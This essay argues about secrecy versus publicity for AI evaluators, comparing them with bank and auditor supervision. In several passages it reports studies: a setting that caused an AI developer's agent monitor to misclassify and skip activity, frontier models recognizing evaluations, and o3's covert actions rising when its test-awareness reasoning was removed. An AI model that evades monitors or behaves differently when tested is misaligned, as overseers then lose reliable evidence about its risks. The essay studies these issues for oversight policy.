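Suppose a company pays a penalty of 100 if it is caught hiding a flaw. Reporting the flaw costs the company 10 if the evaluator keeps it secret and 60 if the evaluator publishes it. The company therefore reports if the chance of detection is above 10 percent when reports are secret, or above 60 percent when they are published.

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty for hiding the flaw | Does the company report under secrecy? | Does it report under publicity? |
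|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | No | No |
| 30% | 30 | Yes | No |
| 70% | 70 | Yes | Yes |

Secrecy makes a difference only in the middle row, which might well describe an evaluator who sees only what the company sends. If deeper access raises the chance of detection from 30 to 70 percent, the company reports the flaw even though the public will read about it. Deeper access can therefore partly replace the secrecy that encourages banks to report problems.

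Some evidence suggests that access makes this kind of difference. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

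However, the example assumes that the company knows about the flaw. A company that must publish any flaws it finds may prefer not to look for them. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running their own tests.

It also treats the chance of detection as fixed, but developers now grant access voluntarily and can respond to an embarrassing report by granting less. Charnock and colleagues mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. A company that used such a clause could lower the chance of detection back to 30 percent, so deeper access can reliably replace secrecy only if the company cannot revoke it.

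The penalty is the least realistic part. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR cannot impose private sanctions and can penalize a company only through publicity. If METR had to keep everything secret, the penalty for hiding a flaw would almost disappear, and the company would have little reason to report. The argument from candor therefore supports secrecy only for a supervisor with powers other than publicity. Even then, the company may lose far more than 10 by reporting in secret if the supervisor can respond by stopping a training run.

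### Business secrets

AI developers have at least as good a claim to business secrets as banks do, because a competitor that learns of a better training method may be able to use it almost immediately. This is a reason to hide how a company builds its models, but much of the evidence about risk reveals little about that. For example, if a company disclosed that its monitor missed 5 percent of forbidden actions in a test, a competitor would learn nothing about how to train a better model. It would learn a lot from a list of the company's training data.

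Some evidence of risk is harder to separate from trade secrets. The measures of research progress that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment may show both how fast the risk is growing and which methods work. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain why this overlap is unusually large in AI. A regulator can largely judge a car by testing the finished product, but judging a frontier model requires access to its training data and procedures, and frontier models cost too much for a government or university laboratory to reproduce. This is a strong reason to show trade secrets to supervisors and a reason to leave some details out of their public reports, but it does not justify hiding their conclusions.

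The *AI 2040 transparency plan* goes to the other extreme. Its preferred option, "total research transparency", would let the public immediately see almost all of the developers' algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs. The plan argues mainly that this would help governments and companies make better decisions, and also that it would make it harder for them to abuse their power. Total transparency would also leave little to redact. But it would give the best methods to developers with worse safeguards. The proposal is part of a wider plan for managing AI, and would probably be much more dangerous on its own.

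### Misuse

Publishing some findings would help attackers, and this reason for secrecy is stronger in AI than in banking. Most criticisms of a bank, such as that it estimates withdrawals poorly, are useless to a thief. Many of the most important findings about an AI model concern what it could help a criminal do and how someone might get around its safeguards.

Publishing an unrepaired flaw is the closest thing in AI to causing a bank run, because the publication itself does the damage, possibly before the company can react. The danger usually ends once the company has repaired the flaw, which justifies delaying publication until then. However, a method for getting a model to give instructions for a biological weapon may need to stay secret indefinitely.

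An evaluator can often describe a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. Charnock and colleagues write that one setting could hide an agent's activity from Anthropic's monitor. They do not name the setting, but readers don't need its name to judge the monitor. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly favored giving the public the broader insights and giving trusted technical bodies the detailed scenarios and numbers. They thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to others than its exact values.

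The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for named sites, placing each reactor in one of five performance categories. In the ratings for 2025, 90 of the 95 US reactors were in the best category and five in the second, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). Cybersecurity findings are published in less detail. In a June summary, the commission's inspector general (NRC OIG, 2026) disclosed that inspectors had found "hundreds" of cybersecurity deficiencies since 2022, but did not name the plants.

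### Gaming

Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret, above all from the developer, which could otherwise train its model to pass. Bank secrecy would not help much with this, because it mainly keeps information from the public.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) finds that current methods are particularly bad at protecting the evaluator's secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest planting distinctive data in a test so that the evaluator can later check whether a model was trained on it, instead of relying only on the developer's promise.

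AI models can undermine a test even if nobody at the company tries to cheat. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, note that frontier models can recognize an evaluation and work out its purpose. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on o3, an older OpenAI model. When researchers removed the model's reasoning about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent.

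A model can be aware that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic's analysis of the internal workings of its Mythos Preview model found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for awareness that the model put into words. An evaluator who could read only the text would have missed most of it. Here too, deeper access partly substitutes for secrecy, since a test is harder to game if the evaluator can see what is happening inside the model.

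None of this requires keeping results secret. An evaluator can publish a model's score and a few sample questions, then release the remaining questions when it retires the test.

### Why AI needs more publicity than banking

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives the best argument against copying bank secrecy. She thinks the science on the risk of humanity losing control of AI is too young for anyone to rely on an evaluator's unexplained verdict. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test results, but outsiders can hardly tell whether a model is safe or has only learned to pass the tests. The companies' safety claims are often too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute.

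She therefore wants evaluators to produce evidence instead of certifying claims, and to publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but would not have to accept their judgment on difficult scientific questions.

Cotra expects three benefits. Developers could copy each other's safety practices, which they now learn about mostly from public documents because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Independent scientists, who have less to gain from fast progress than the companies' employees do, could help set safety standards. The public could also judge the evaluators, so a developer would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. This scrutiny would expose Cotra's own employer to criticism, which makes her argument more persuasive.

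Her argument applies less to simple facts. Readers do not need the full file to understand an evaluator's confirmation that a developer ran a promised test before releasing a model. They need much more to assess a conclusion that the model poses a "low" risk. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* similarly distinguishes generating facts from analyzing evidence, and suggests that the two may need quite different skills. If the evaluator inside a company publishes the facts, someone else can do the analysis.

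Bank examiners also make debatable judgments, as they did when they rated Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity as strong. But people outside a bank can look up its capital ratio, and AI has no equivalent. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors of frontier developers have no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to use. Inventing a single safety score would not solve this, because developers would optimize for the score, a problem that Gasser et al. describe.

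Hadfield and Koh also point out that when a tax inspector reads a company's private accounts, legislators have already decided what the company owes and what the inspector may see. Governments do not yet know whether or how to regulate AI. Bank secrecy hides how well a bank follows published rules, but similar secrecy about AI would hide the facts that legislators need to write the rules.

The people at risk are also different. A bank failure can hurt people who never used the bank, especially in a financial crisis, but insurance protects most depositors, and investors chose to take a risk. Someone whose hospital loses its computers in an AI-assisted attack may never have dealt with the AI developer, and she cannot protect herself by switching to another one. She can press for better rules, but only if she knows that something is wrong.

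Secrecy would also make it easier for developers to advertise selectively. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) note that AI evaluations serve simultaneously as marketing, governance tools, and evidence for or against regulation. A company that controls what evaluators may publish can promote the good results and withhold the rest.

Bank regulators forbid banks to reveal even a good rating, so that silence does not mark a bank as weak. *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) explains that if disclosure were optional, the best banks would publish their ratings first. The next best would then publish too, so that nobody mistook them for the worst, and soon only the weakest would be silent. This would be dangerous in banking because the silent banks might face a run, but it would be useful among AI developers as long as the verdicts were comparable and the companies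 could not choose lenient evaluators.

### The case for confidential audits

Supporters of confidential oversight can reply that raw evidence is of little use to people who cannot interpret it. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce justified trust, because many details should stay private and take expertise to understand. In their plan, auditors would see far more than the public could. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary, which the auditor would confirm was fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions, and another auditor with the same access could repeat the important steps of the audit.

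Review by a second expert is a serious answer to the objection that nobody can check the evaluator. An expert with the complete file may catch more mistakes than a thousand readers of a heavily redacted one. Developers may also give more access to an auditor who publishes less. But financial auditors can give a brief opinion because investors know which accounting rules the auditors applied. Until AI has comparable rules, two auditors could agree that a risk is acceptable because they share an assumption that most outsiders would reject.

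Legal protection could also encourage candor without secrecy. Participants in the workshop on risk modeling wanted safe harbors, which would limit a company's liability for what it discloses, because companies may otherwise suppress information about risks. If lawsuits made up half of the reporting cost of 60 in the invented example, a safe harbor could cut the cost to 30, and the company would report whenever the chance of detection was above 30 percent. Congress would have to draft the safe harbor narrowly. It could protect a company from being sued for reporting a flaw while still allowing lawsuits over the harm the flaw causes.

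### Middle courses

Supervisors could publish their verdict on each developer and keep the evidence secret. This would be better than bank secrecy, because the public would at least know which company had a problem. But the supervision of US auditors shows that outsiders may learn little from a verdict.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms and must publish a report on each inspection. At the four largest firms, the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 26 percent in the 2023 inspections to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). At Ernst & Young, it fell from 37 to 28 to 5 percent. The article estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that the four firms' latest improvement was due to chance.

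The firms may have become much better at auditing, or the board overseeing them may have become more lenient, since the Securities and Exchange Commission had replaced all but one of its members and cut its budget. The firms can challenge draft findings in private, and outsiders cannot see whether the board dropped any findings as a result. If an AI supervisor published only "low risk" or "high risk" verdicts, outsiders would have the same doubt whenever the verdicts improved.

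A duty to disclose redactions would burden developers very little. Charnock and colleagues want every evaluator to publish a detailed report at least once a quarter and to disclose, as METR already can, whether the company removed anything important. Readers cannot judge the hidden evidence from such a notice, so it would be more useful if an independent person could read the missing passage and restore it. Evaluators should also report when a company denies them access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

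Delayed release suits flaws that a company can fix. PCAOB's *Remediation* explains that the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret at first, and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. Publication therefore penalizes firms that do nothing. The board still uses this rule, and released additional parts of two earlier reports on September 1, 2026 (PCAOB 2026).

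The method can be slow. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues* reports that criticisms of Deloitte from 2021 inspections became public only in February 2025, and that firms can prolong the process by negotiating over the repairs. An AI developer might replace its model several times in that period. A deadline of perhaps 90 days, with extensions only for flaws that attackers could still exploit, would suit AI better. The supervisor should also publish the flaws that companies repair on time. Otherwise, outsiders would not notice a developer that kept making the same mistake and quickly fixing it.

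Finally, members of Congress could read the secret findings in confidence, so that someone outside both the company and the agency could check whether the supervisor had become too lenient. The law should grant this access explicitly. According to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Congress could probably obtain the PCAOB's private inspection files because the secrecy rule has an exception for information "presented in connection with a public proceeding", but no court has decided whether a congressional hearing counts. Legislators would also need technical staff who could read the files with them.

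Confidential access would not satisfy Cotra, since independent scientists still could not examine the evidence. It would also limit what legislators could say in public. A senator who learned from a secret file that a developer was taking reckless risks could vote for a stricter law but could not tell voters why.
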